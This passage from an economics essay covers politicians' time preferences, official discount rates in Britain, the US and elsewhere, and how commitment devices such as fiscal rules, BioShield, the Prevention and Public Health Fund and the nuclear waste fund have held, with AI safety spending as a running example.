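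An extra $4.31 million for waiting another eighteen months is a return of about 27% a year, which is many times the official British discount rate but typical of experiments. *Individual Discount Rates*, a meta-analysis, finds an average of 33% a year after correcting for publication bias. The task doesn't measure present bias (β), because neither option is immediate, so a legislator who discounts at 27% a year could still keep every promise.

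Legislators who read a version of the task that mentioned a coming election wanted about $0.6 million more to wait than other legislators did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those with safe seats reacted at least as strongly as those without. These results don't clearly support Harstad and Kessler's model, in which fear of losing office produces present bias, but one hypothetical task is a weak test.

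Two other tasks bear more directly on keeping a commitment. In the first, a government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses and recovered either $50 million or $200 million less than planned. Officials wanted another $100 million to extend the programme for a year, and projected that this would recover the whole shortfall. Among legislators, 84% voted for the extension, compared with 71% of citizens, and legislators supported it more than citizens did in all three countries. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a response to sunk costs, money already spent that should not affect a decision. However, the officials' projection is a good reason to vote yes, and the size of the loss made no clear difference to support.

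The second task offered a choice between a plan with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and one with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers described one of them, chosen at random, as current policy. Legislators picked the plan labelled as current 67% of the time and citizens 64% of the time. The difference came mostly from Canada, where the figures were 76% and 60%, compared with 64% and 65% in Belgium.

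Both tendencies would help a safety programme that is already running. They would make a legislator reluctant to close a testing institute with staff and years of spending behind it, and just as reluctant to open one that has only been promised. A government that wants its programme to survive may therefore do better to start a small one now than to announce a large one for later. But the same tendencies would also protect a useless programme.

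Politicians also choose long-term options more often than their reputation suggests. *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, 2023) surveyed more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians about what to do with a failing bridge. Emergency repairs would take a few months and last ten years. A new bridge would take five years to build, divert traffic throughout, and last at least sixty years. In each of three annual surveys, most politicians chose the new bridge.

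After the first survey, the researchers rewrote the question to emphasise longer commutes and frustrated residents, and support for the new bridge fell by 12 percentage points. Among politicians who answered both versions, it fell by 11 points. Making short-term costs vivid therefore changes minds even when the rest of the choice stays almost the same. Costs usually become more vivid as they approach, so this could lead politicians to abandon a plan for reasons unrelated to β.

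Politicians who thought that voters focus on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters look further ahead. The belief may influence the choice, or politicians who like long-term projects may prefer to think that voters like them too. The time until the next election made no detectable difference. Sheffer and colleagues suggest that this may be because Canadian local politicians usually win re-election.

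In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) studied how politicians treat other people's impatience. In their experiment, 423 German state and federal legislators decided which payment options a citizen could choose from, knowing that a real citizen might receive their list. One set of options was €16 in six months; €2 at once plus €10 in six months; or €4 at once plus €2 in six months. In another version, every payment came at least a month later.

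The legislators restricted options about equally whether or not an immediate payment was on offer, and more than half removed impatient options even when every payment was delayed. Many economists think a government should override an impatient choice only when something immediate is on offer, because only then can present bias distort the choice. The legislators seem to regard heavy discounting as a mistake in itself. This shows some sympathy for the reasoning behind commitment devices, but legislators sacrifice nothing when they restrict a citizen's choices, unlike when they restrict their own.

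### Why voters discount

Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, tested whether voters care how soon a policy's benefits arrive. They gave 1,067 American adults a short brief explaining that Social Security, the public pension system, would run into financial trouble, and that a small tax rise and benefit cut now would prevent much larger ones later. They randomly varied whether the trouble would begin in 5, 10 or 40 years. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform was 0.10 higher with the 5-year date than with the 40-year date, about the same as the difference associated with a college degree.

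Contrary to what discounting formulas assume, the respondents reacted to how far away the benefit was but not to whether its size compensated for the wait. When the benefits were the same size at every date, the reform's yearly return fell from about 15% with a five-year delay to 2% with a forty-year delay. In other versions, the researchers made later benefits larger to keep the return constant, and timing mattered just as much.

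Doubt about government seems to explain much of the effect. Among respondents who said people in government waste a lot of tax money, willingness to pay for the reform was 18 points lower on a 100-point scale when the benefit was forty years away instead of five. Among more trusting respondents, timing made no detectable difference.

This result calls for some caution because the researchers could not assign trust at random, and only one of their three trust questions produced the pattern. The pattern was strongest among respondents who had not read a reassurance that the reform would work. A fuller article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), added a second wave of respondents and reached the same conclusion. It attributes much of the discounting to uncertainty about whether policies will work and whether politicians will keep long-term commitments, and finds little evidence of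 impatience.

Election results also suggest that voters neglect prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election results with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness beforehand. The reason may not be discounting, since relief is easier to notice than harm that preparation prevented. Jacobs and Matthews point out that Healy and Malhotra found no effect of timing itself, perhaps because the timing varied by only two years. The benefits of spending on AI safety are similarly hard to notice, since the main one is preventing a disaster.

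If voters discount future benefits because they doubt that government will deliver them, cancelling programmes can lead to more cancellations. Voters who believe there is a 2% chance each year that the government will drop a programme will give a benefit ten years away 82% of its full weight. If a series of cancellations raises their estimate to 5% a year, the weight falls to 60%, although they care about the future as much as before. Politicians then gain less support by funding long-term programmes, so they cancel more of them.

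This cycle can occur even if nobody is present-biased or time-inconsistent. It is plausible that broken promises cause distrust, but Jacobs and Matthews did not test this. If they do, a commitment device is useful even when the government has no temptation to renege, because it gives voters a reason to believe that the benefit will come. Keeping a few small promises on time might do the same.

### From the laboratory to the ministry

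None of the experiments with politicians gave the same person the same choice twice, in advance and again when the cost was due, so none could reveal a preference reversal. The direct evidence of reversals comes from students, online workers and health workers, and applying it to legislators requires assuming that they are similar to other people. They do seem similar, since politicians' answers were close to the public's in both the community-centre task and the German experiment. Ambuehl and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Kertzer (2020) that found smaller gaps between elites and the public than people commonly believe.

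It is harder to say what counts as immediate for an institution. Imai and colleagues describe an experiment by Augenblick (2018) in which a delay of a few hours considerably weakened present bias. If only the next few hours count as immediate, a ministry that fixes its spending months in advance is choosing between two future dates, and β cancels out. If officials treat all spending in the current budget as immediate, β applies in full. An experiment that lasts three weeks cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and which one holds matters more for a safety budget than whether β is 0.75 or 0.94.

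The stakes also differed. Participants in the laboratory studies made real choices about small sums and short tasks, while the legislators made hypothetical choices about millions of dollars and lost nothing by choosing the new bridge. The experiments resemble company executives' decisions even less, because a rival may launch first while executives wait, and none of the tasks included a rival.

The comparisons probably apply more widely than the exact numbers. People are more present-biased about work than about money, and the pairs of health workers were more present-biased than individuals. But a β of 0.938 is an average over people choosing for themselves, and an official who applies a prescribed discount rate is not acting on personal impatience.

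## Official discount rates and how they have changed

Governments prescribe a discount rate so that different departments compare costs and benefits on the same terms. Economists usually advise on the rate, and a finance ministry or budget office adopts it. Some of these rules have lasted decades, but one American rule lasted about fifteen months.

### How Britain set and revised its rate

*Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) traces the British rate back to 1967, when the Treasury told nationalised industries to use 8%, roughly the return that private companies sought on low-risk projects. The Treasury raised the rate to 10% in 1969, partly because money was short after the devaluation of sterling. By 1980 it thought 5% was the ideal rate, but departments agreed to use 7% for most appraisals because their staff tended to overestimate benefits. The 10% and 7% rates are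 weak evidence of how much anyone valued the future, because the first helped to ration money and the second helped to correct for optimism.

The UK Treasury cut its rate from 6% to 3.5% in the 2003 edition of the Green Book, its appraisal manual, and became the first finance ministry to prescribe lower rates for distant years. The 3.5% comes from the Ramsey formula, with pure time preference (u) at 0.5%, the elasticity of marginal utility (η) at 1 and growth in consumption per head (g) at 2%, plus 1% for "catastrophic risk". The growth figure is the average for 1949 to 1999, and the Treasury was still using it in early 2026.

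The extra 1% covers existential risk, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in proportions the Treasury never specified. If all of it were the yearly chance of societal collapse, the chance over a century would be 63%. Discounting a safety programme for a danger it is meant to reduce also makes little sense. Freeman and Groom think the 1% overstates the risk of collapse. They would keep the number but justify it as a premium for projects whose benefits are greatest when the economy is doing well.

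The revision began with complaints from regional governments that the Green Book held back investment outside London and undervalued projects with long-term benefits. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor (finance minister), announced a review of the manual in January 2025, and the Treasury later appointed Freeman and Groom to examine the discount rate. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted half a percentage point for the possibility of economic disaster, arriving at 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, foreign practice and a survey, they settled on 2%, plus 1% for risk.

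The Treasury was free to reject their advice, but Reeves's successor, John Healey, confirmed the cut to 3% in the autumn Budget. According to the University of York, ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The safety programme that costs 100 and returns 140 ten years later narrowly failed at 3.5%, but it passes at 3% because it needs to return only about 134.

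Freeman and Groom also recommended 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. They recommended no standard rate beyond that, because small errors in the rate compound into very large ones. Decisions could still reverse under this schedule, because each appraisal restarts the count of years. A cost of 100 in year 30 would require a benefit of 210 in year 60 when first appraised, but 243 when the cost fell due, the same proportional increase as under the old schedule.

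Freeman and Groom's most relevant proposal for AI is a rate of 1.5% for what they call social insurance projects, such as pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism, which pay off mainly in disasters. If a department persuaded the Treasury to treat AI safety the same way, an investment of 100 would need to return only 116 after ten years. But Freeman and Groom also list catastrophic AI disruption among the dangers to which people may be unable to attach meaningful probabilities, and for which "discounting is toothless". They add that people often use this argument when probabilities are merely hard to estimate. Getting the lower rate for an AI safety programme would therefore depend on officials being willing to defend a probability of disaster, such as the 1% that Jones assumed.

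### Other countries' schedules

France and Norway also relied on expert groups. A French commission chaired by Daniel Lebègue proposed the steep 2005 schedule. In Norway, a committee chaired by Kåre Hagen reported in 2012, and the finance ministry adopted its declining rates in 2014. The table gives the rates that Freeman and Groom list for several countries, with the earlier French and British schedules for comparison. Most of these rates include a premium for risk.

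| Rule | Rate in the first decades | Later rates | Weight today on a benefit in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2003 | 3.5% | 3.0% from year 31, 2.5% from year 76 | 0.356 |
| Britain, as recommended in 2026 | 3.0% | 2.5% from year 31, 2.25% from year 76 | 0.412 |
| France, 2005 | 4.0% | 2.0% from year 31 | 0.308 |
| France, 2023 | 3.2% | valid only until 2070 | 0.389 |
| Norway, 2021 | 4.0% | 3.0% from year 41, 2.0% from year 76 | 0.308 |
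| Denmark, 2021 | 3.5% | 2.5% from year 36, 1.5% from year 71 | 0.356 |
| Netherlands, 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% from year 36 | 0.437 |
| United States, 2003 | 3% and 7% | the same, with lower rates as an extra test | 0.412 and 0.131 |
| United States, 2023 | 2.0%, or 3.1% with a risk premium | declining in the long term | 0.552, or 0.400 |

France's current rate applies until 2070, whereas the other schedules count years from the appraisal. A French official who appraises a project in 2026 and again in 2040 will use 3.2% for every year up to 2070 both times, unless the government changes the rate. Strotz's birthday champagne example also depended on a calendar date, and it caused no preference reversals.

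### The American reversal

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues two circulars on discounting, A-4 for regulations and A-94 for federal programmes. In 1992 it set the A-94 rate at 7%, about what private investment earned before tax. In 2003 it told regulators to calculate every result twice, at 7% to reflect displaced investment and at 3% to reflect displaced consumption. The 3% was the average real yield on ten-year government bonds over the previous thirty years.

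OMB repeated the bond calculation with newer data in 2023, under President Biden. Its draft proposed 1.7%, and an adjustment to the measure of inflation raised the final figure to 2%. OMB also dropped the 7% rate and let the 2% rate decline over long horizons. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, it planned to update the rate every three years to keep it current. Newell and Pizer had suggested a similar remedy for declining schedules.

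The new rules were barely used. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*, the revised circular applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to the remaining final regulations from 1 January 2025. President Trump took office that month and ordered OMB to restore the 2003 version, which it did in February. In April the budget director also restored the 1992 rules for federal programmes, "effective immediately" (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

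The 2023 version of A-94 allowed a rate of 3.1% for a project of average risk, so a federal safety programme that cost 100 and paid off after ten years had to return 136. At 7% it must return 197. A programme that returns 140 would have passed in 2024 and failed in the summer of 2025 with the same costs and benefits.

The official cost of carbon dioxide, the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne, changed even more. A working group of federal agencies had put it at $51 for emissions in 2020 using a 3% rate, and at $76 using 2.5%. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new estimates of $120 at 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. The central estimate rose from $51 to $190 partly because of the lower rate and partly because the EPA used newer models of the climate and the damage from climate change, which explain most of the increase from $76 to $120 at 2.5%. In January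 2025 Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes a smaller consequence, the EPA's removal of the link to the 2% guidance from a tool that estimates the health benefits of cleaner air.

Of the five reasons for dropping a promise, a change of leadership best explains why the United States cancelled its 2023 rules. New information does not explain it, because nothing about interest rates or growth in early 2025 supported a return to the old figures. Freeman and Groom point out that the American rate is now based partly on bond yields from before 1975 and on no economic data from after 2003. The cancellation was not a preference reversal either, because the president who cancelled the rules had not made them, and he had already disbanded an earlier version of the carbon working group in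 2017. The 2023 revision did draw on new information, since bond yields had fallen, but it too began with a presidential order.

The commitment to the 2% rate was also weak because Congress had not written it into law, so one president could replace it as easily as another had introduced it. The 2003 circular was just as easy to revoke, but it lasted twenty years under presidents of both parties because nobody with the power to replace it wanted to do so badly enough.

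A high rate also suits a government that wants fewer regulations. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a guide from the OMB office that reviews regulations, notes that the benefits of a regulation never arrive much before its costs. Raising the discount rate therefore almost always weakens the case for regulating. Both administrations probably chose a rate partly for its effect on regulation, in which case the rate reflects their views on regulation more than their patience.

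### What economists and house buyers would choose

A survey in *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives some idea of what rate economists would choose without these pressures. It asked about 200 economists who had published on discounting for their preferred long-term rate, excluding any risk premium. The median answer was 2% and the mean 2.27%, and about nine in ten would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. OMB's 2% in 2023 and the British review's 2% before its risk premium match the median. A rate of 7% is far outside the range, but OMB chose it to measure what private investors earn, which is a different question.

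For their 2026 review, Freeman and Groom ran a survey that anyone could answer, though they publicised it mainly among academics. Respondents strongly favoured rates that vary with the horizon. Many expected consumption growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% a year over the next century, which is itself a reason for the rate to decline. People who answer an open survey about discounting probably have stronger views on it than most economists. It's also hard to separate their forecasts from their ethical views, as it was with Weitzman's respondents.

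Markets offer evidence about what people do with their own money, though few assets have prices that depend on events a century away. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, found one in the housing markets of Britain and Singapore. A buyer there can own a home for ever (a freehold) or for a fixed term (a leasehold), often of 99 or 999 years. The difference in price between two otherwise identical homes is what buyers will pay today for everything that happens after the lease ends. If buyers discount at a rate r and rents grow at a rate g, a lease of T years should sell for less than the freehold by the fraction

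e^(−(r − g)T).

If buyers discounted housing income at 7% a year and rents grew at 0.7%, a 100-year lease would sell for only 0.2% less than a freehold. Giglio and colleagues found a gap of more than 10%, and concluded that buyers discount housing income a century away at less than 2.6% a year.

Buyers might pay more for a freehold whatever they think of the distant future, because leaseholders have a landlord who may charge fees or forbid alterations. But leases with more than 700 years left sold for about as much as freeholds, which suggests that the landlord is not the main reason for the price gap. Mortgage lenders are also wary of short leases, which could lower the price of a lease long before it ends. Housing is a risky asset too, so a government should not use its discount rate for a benefit that is certain, or for a programme whose benefits come in disasters.

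A more basic difficulty is that a house buyer doesn't have to care about the next century. Someone who buys a freehold and moves after ten years can recover the value of the distant rents from the next buyer. The prices show that a market can put a high value on the distant future when people can trade claims on it, but a minister who pays for AI safety research cannot sell a claim on the benefits of preventing future disasters.

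### Does the rate decide what gets funded?

A government can adopt a schedule of discount rates and still choose projects on other grounds. Sweden and Norway both calculate benefit-cost ratios for road investments. *Does Benefit–Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015) found that projects with higher ratios were more likely to get funding in Sweden, but not in Norway. Norway's carefully designed discount rates therefore probably had little effect on which roads it built.

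British practice also leaves room for judgement. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026) explains that officials should not reject a proposal because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a threshold, and that a proposal with a ratio below one may still be good value if it has benefits that nobody can price. Officials may use these ratios, which depend on the discount rate, to compare different ways of reaching the same objective, but not to compare proposals with different objectives. They could use the ratios to choose between two programmes for testing AI models, but not to decide whether testing deserves funding more than a hospital.

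Ministers also set total spending before appraisal begins, and most proposals draw on a department's existing budget. Freeman and Groom therefore call a change in the discount rate a zero-sum game, since it favours some projects at the expense of others. The British cut to 3% may help long-term safety research compete with short-term work in the same department, but it will not increase the department's budget.

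It is unclear whether any government has applied its discount schedule to AI safety spending. This should become easier to find out in Britain, where the Treasury has started to publish business cases for major programmes. Even if a department has done the calculation, its safety budget will depend more on what it received in the last spending review, what its minister wants, and how its other programmes are doing. Officials would also struggle to put a price on the benefit, and an error there could easily outweigh the difference between discount rates of 3% and 3.5%, because a benefit ten years away is worth only 5% more at the lower rate.

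The British government also uses several rates at once. It discounts public sector pensions at 1.7% above inflation, its forecast of long-term economic growth, and compensation for serious injuries at 0.5%, based on what a cautious investor could earn. Freeman and Groom suspect that separate teams chose these rates without much coordination. Each rate has a sensible purpose, but they cannot all measure how much one government cares about the future. Staff are meant to use an official rate to compare options once they have a budget. Measuring the government's patience would require looking at what it gives up this year for benefits that will arrive after it leaves office.

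## Commitment devices in public finance and how they have held

Governments sometimes pay for benefits that will arrive after they leave office, and many have tried to stop their successors from taking the money back. They have capped their own borrowing, created reserves meant to outlast a parliament, signed contracts that courts can enforce, and given decisions to officials whom ministers cannot overrule. Some of these commitment devices are decades old, so they offer better evidence than AI safety programmes can of what happens to a commitment after the people who made it leave office.

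### Limits on borrowing

A fiscal rule is a numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt or spending. The best-documented ones belong to the European Union, whose members agreed in the 1990s to keep deficits within 3% of GDP and to bring public debt down towards 60%. Later reforms added limits on the structural deficit, which excludes the effects of booms and recessions, and on spending growth.

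The European Commission's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's results with these four limits and ignores the many exceptions that EU law allows. Its data for 1998 to 2021 show that governments met the limits slightly more than half the time. Sweden, Denmark and Estonia complied at least two-thirds of the time, while France, Italy, Greece and Portugal complied a third of the time or less. Countries with low debt complied 67% of the time, compared with 33% for countries with debt above 90% of GDP.

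EU governments complied with fiscal limits most when a strong economy made it easy. Booms automatically shrink deficits by raising tax receipts, and in 2007 more than 80% of EU countries met the deficit and debt limits. Far fewer met the limits that exclude the boom's effects, and the financial crisis then drove up debts sharply. Compliance with the deficit limit improved in a weak economy only once, between 2011 and 2013, when investors were demanding high interest from indebted governments and several governments depended on conditional emergency loans.

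The official penalties had less force. No government paid a fine for an excessive deficit in the first 25 years of the rules. In November 2003, finance ministers from the member states refused to step up proceedings against Germany and France, and in 2005 they revised the rules. Ministers who judge each other's budgets have a reason to be lenient, since their own may be judged next. After 2011, the rules treated a country that missed certain targets by up to 0.5% of GDP as broadly compliant, and average shortfalls shrank until they were close to 0.5%. Many governments were apparently aiming for the largest permitted shortfall instead of the target.

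The latest reform eased the requirements for the most indebted countries. Under the tracker's older definition, a country with debt of 140% of GDP had to reduce it each year by a twentieth of the excess over 60%, or 4 percentage points. From 2025, it needs to reduce it by only 1 point a year. The easier requirement may be a sensible response to how often these countries missed the old targets, but it also rewards those that made little effort to meet them.

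Fiscal rules are hard to enforce with the right strictness. In October 2025, the EU's independent fiscal advisers complained that the Commission had relaxed its supervision during the change of rules, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*. Less than five months later, they warned that it was applying the new rules too mechanically.

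All five reasons for dropping a promise probably contributed to this record. Recessions bring new information, elections bring new ministers, and each large country that goes unpunished for breaking the rules makes restraint less attractive to the others. Rules without fines may never have constrained unwilling governments. The best evidence of preference reversals is that governments failed to save in the good years before 2008 and 2020, when they faced no emergency, though some may have mistaken a boom for lasting growth.

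Fiscal rules may reduce borrowing even when compliance is low, since governments might have borrowed even more without them. This effect is difficult to measure because cautious governments are more likely to adopt a rule and would borrow less anyway. Friedrich Heinemann, Marc-Daniel Moessinger and Mustafa Yeter pooled about 30 studies in 2018 and found that fiscal rules are associated with smaller deficits, but that the association is weaker in studies that account for this problem.

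Italy provided something closer to an experiment. The central government limited towns' budgets in 1999 and exempted towns with fewer than 5,000 inhabitants in 2001. Veronica Grembi, Tommaso Nannicini and Ugo Troiano compared towns just above and just below the threshold, before and after the change. The exempt towns ran larger deficits and charged lower taxes, especially where the mayor could stand for re-election and where voters were older. The limits therefore worked, but a higher level of government had imposed them, and a national government that writes its own rule has no government above it.

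### A reserve for drugs with one customer

After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the United States wanted vaccines and treatments for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Drug companies had little reason to develop them because almost nobody would buy them unless an attack occurred. Congress responded with Project BioShield, which let officials promise to buy a product up to ten years before it was ready. Congress also approved $5.593 billion for fiscal years 2004 to 2013 in a single vote, an arrangement called an advance appropriation.

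*The Project BioShield Act*, a report by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises Congress, traces where the money went:

| Use | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts to buy drugs and vaccines | about $3,300 million | 59% |
| Earlier-stage development of similar products | $1,825 million | 33% |
| Basic research on infectious diseases | $304 million | 5% |
| Preparing for pandemic influenza | $137 million | 2% |
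| Cancelled | $25 million | less than 1% |

Congress took only the $25 million in the first five years. It took the other $2.27 billion between 2009 and 2013, always by moving it to related work.

New information explains much of this. The first contract, worth $879 million, was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen. Officials cancelled it in 2006 when VaxGen missed a milestone. A promise to buy the finished product was evidently not enough to get a small company through development, and that same year Congress created an agency to support that stage. Most of the later transfers paid for the agency's work. The membership of Congress had also changed since 2004, but rivals played no part.

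Impatience may explain why Congress took the money from the reserve. Paying for the new agency out of the ordinary budget would have cost $415 million a year from 2011 to 2013, and Congress avoided that by using money it had already set aside. In Bisin and colleagues' model, voters undo their savings in a similar way, by borrowing against an account they cannot withdraw from. Impatience does not explain why Congress chose research, because its benefits usually come later than those of a finished drug.

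The reserve bound Congress only loosely, because any later law could cancel or move the money. Signed contracts protected the money better because they gave companies a claim on it, and the $3.3 billion that officials committed through contracts stayed with the programme.

The advance appropriation still seems to have raised spending. Even after the transfers, officials committed an average of $330 million a year from it. When it ran out, Congress authorised up to $2.8 billion for the next five years, an average of $560 million a year, but provided only $255 million in the first.

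### The fund that was always going to grow later

Congress gave the Prevention and Public Health Fund stronger protection on paper. The 2010 health care law created the fund as mandatory spending, which continues every year unless a new law stops it. According to the American Public Health Association, this was supposed to protect the money from yearly budget negotiations. The fund would start at $500 million, reach $2 billion a year in 2015 and stay there permanently.

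Congress has amended the fund five times. Four of the amendments moved the date at which it would reach $2 billion, as the figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Prevention and Public Health Fund* (2024) show:

| Year the law passed | When the fund would reach $2 billion a year |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 2015 |
| 2012 | 2022 |
| 2016 | 2025 |
| 2018 | after 2026 |
| 2022 | 2030 |

The other law, in 2017, kept the same date but reduced funding for the years before it. From 2010 to 2023 the fund paid out $12.3 billion, or 53% of the $23 billion in the original schedule.

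This looks very much like the naive agency that postponed its safety programme every year and kept promising to start it the next. Congress repeatedly found the current cost too high but still endorsed the full amount for later. Changes in party control explain some of the cuts, because Republicans had opposed the 2010 law and controlled at least one chamber in 2012, 2016, 2017 and 2018. But Democrats controlled both chambers in December 2022 and postponed the increase again.

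The way Congress counts costs may also explain why legislators left the distant $2 billion in place. Most of the amendments used the cuts to pay for something else in the same law. The 2012 law, for example, took $6.25 billion from the fund over nine years. Congress usually adds up a law's costs and savings over about ten years, so cancelling payments beyond that period would have produced no savings to spend.

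The guarantee probably made the fund a target. In 2012, the fund already had mandatory money scheduled for 2019, so cutting it counted as a saving. Congress could not save money by cancelling ordinary appropriations for 2019, because it had not made them yet. Committing money far in advance therefore also gives later legislators something to cut to pay for other measures.

The fund's vague purpose also weakened it. In 2013, the health secretary used $454 million, almost half of that year's money, to help people enrol in health insurance, arguing that insured people get more preventive care. Supporters and opponents of the fund both objected, and from 2014 Congress specified which programmes would receive the money.

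Most of the money went to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. After inflation, the CDC's core funding never rose above its 2010 level through 2023, although the fund supplied between 7% and 13% of it from 2011 onwards. Congress may have used the protected money to replace ordinary funding, and a government could do the same with a locked AI safety fund. The CDC might have had less without the fund, but its core funding did not increase overall as the fund's designers wanted.

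The 2027 budget request would eliminate the fund instead of postponing the full amount again, according to a CDC budget table. The likely cause here is a change of leadership, since NACCHO, an association of local health departments, notes that the administration has tried to eliminate the fund before.

### Paying for nuclear waste that nobody collects

Nobody could sue Congress for taking money from either fund. The American nuclear waste programme avoided this weakness by using contracts. Under a 1982 law, electricity companies paid fees into a Nuclear Waste Fund, and in return the Department of Energy agreed to start taking their spent fuel by 31 January 1998. The department missed the deadline and still has not taken the fuel.

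Money was not the problem. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives the totals from 1983 to September 2025:

| | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Received from electricity companies | 21.8 |
| Interest and other investment income | 37.3 |
| Received from the government for defence waste | 3.8 |
| Spent on the waste programme | 11.5 |
| Balance | 51.4 |

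The fund now holds more than twice what the companies have paid into it. In fiscal 2025 it gained $1.9 billion in interest and other income, while the whole programme spent $22 million.

Bowen and Ponangi (2026), in *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*, describe how the US nuclear waste programme stalled. Congress originally wanted officials to propose two disposal sites, but in 1987 it told them to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It approved the site in 2002, but Nevada opposed it, and Congress has provided no money to move the project forward since 2010. Electricity companies and state regulators sued in 2011 to end the fee for a disposal service that did not exist, and the Department of Energy suspended it in 2014.

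The companies also sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves, and have been winning since a federal appeals court established the government's liability in 1996. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims called that liability "well established" in 2010. Damages had reached $7.4 billion by 2019, according to ExchangeMonitor's *U.S. Has Paid $7.4B to Nuclear Utilities Over Spent Fuel* (2019). Bureaucracy Times' *The $12.2 Billion Nuclear Waste Bill* (2026), which takes its figures from the department's accounts, puts the total at $12.2 billion by September 2025 and the payments in fiscal 2025 alone at $1.12 billion, about fifty times what the waste programme spent.

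Even such a large penalty gives the officials who could act little reason to do so, because they do not pay it. The Congressional Research Service explains that damages come from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account for claims against the government, and not from the department's budget. Congress does not have to vote on each payment. An energy secretary who opens a disposal site has to fight the host state, while the savings go to the Treasury.

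Delay weakens a penalty too. The earlier penalty of 30 for cancelling a safety programme was enough in a normal year because running the programme meant a loss of only 19.9. If the penalty falls due three years after the cancellation, a government with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.98 values it at 19.8, so it cancels the programme. The nuclear companies often waited much longer than three years for their money.

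The dates for collection have also kept moving. The department once estimated that damages would total about $20.8 billion if it could start taking fuel by 2020. By 2024 it was planning an interim storage site to open by 2046, according to the American Nuclear Society's *U.S. spent fuel liability jumps to $44.5 billion*. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) now gives a total estimate of between $50.8 billion and $56.5 billion, which assumes that Congress provides enough money and changes the law. In July 2026 the government chose five states as candidates for storing the waste, according to Patteson's *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (2026).

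The repeated delays resemble preference reversals, since every government would lose political support now for benefits spread over centuries. Changes of leadership also matter, because no government since 1998 made the original promise. But Nevada's opposition fits none of the five reasons well. The department could keep its promise only if a host state gave way and Congress kept funding the work, and it controlled neither. A court could make the department pay for the failure but could not get the repository built.

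After this experience, the department rewrote the contract for new reactors around 2008 to limit its liability. It now has until ten years after a reactor's licence expires to collect the fuel, which is about seventy years after a typical reactor opens. It owes nothing if Congress's inaction causes the failure, and otherwise pays at most $5 million a year, adjusted for inflation. At the 7% discount rate that American officials use for federal programmes, $5 million due in seventy years is worth about $44,000 today. Bowen and Ponangi conclude that the new contract gives the department almost no incentive to act.

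### Promises that pay out early

Norway's oil fund has lasted better, although no contract protects it. The government began paying oil revenue into the fund in 1996. In 2001 parliament agreed that governments should, over time, spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which was estimated at 4% a year until 2017 and 3% since. The fund was worth about 20 trillion kroner in late 2025, so the guideline allows spending of around 600 billion kroner a year, roughly a quarter of the national budget.

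A majority in parliament could abandon the guideline at any time, yet it has survived changes of government in both directions. One likely reason is that today's voters benefit from the fund every year instead of waiting for a distant payoff. Governments also have some freedom because the limit applies "over time". They spent more than 3% during the pandemic and then came back down. However, the guideline has not been tested very severely, because rising share prices made the fund much larger than expected in 2001 and let governments spend more kroner without exceeding the percentage.

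An advance market commitment is a promise to pay for a product that meets certain standards once somebody makes it. It resembles BioShield, but donors used it to buy vaccines for poor countries. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of fatal pneumonia in children. Manufacturers agreed to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the donors' money roughly doubled what they received for about the first fifth of the doses.

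The donors signed binding agreements with the World Bank, which agreed to pay the manufacturers on time even if a donor was late. A new minister in a donor country therefore could not save money by delaying the vaccines. Deliveries began in 2010, and the programme had reached more than 150 million children by 2020. The promise was easier to keep than one about AI safety research would be, because companies had nearly finished developing the vaccines when the donors signed. It is also much easier to check whether a vaccine works than whether a research programme has made future AI systems safer.

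### Giving the decision to someone else

A government can also commit itself by handing a decision to people with different priorities. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A government that promises low inflation is tempted to let prices rise later, since this can briefly increase employment, and workers who expect this will demand higher wages in advance.

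*Time-inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Hepburn, Helm and Mash, 2004) applies the idea to carbon taxes. Suppose a company can spend 100 on equipment that will cut its emissions by one tonne a year for ten years. If the government promises a tax of 15 a tonne, the equipment saves the company 150, ignoring interest, and is worth buying. Once the company has bought it, the government can lower the tax to 5 to please voters who want cheaper energy, and the company will still keep the equipment and its lower emissions. The equipment then saves only 50, so a company that expects the tax cut will not buy it.

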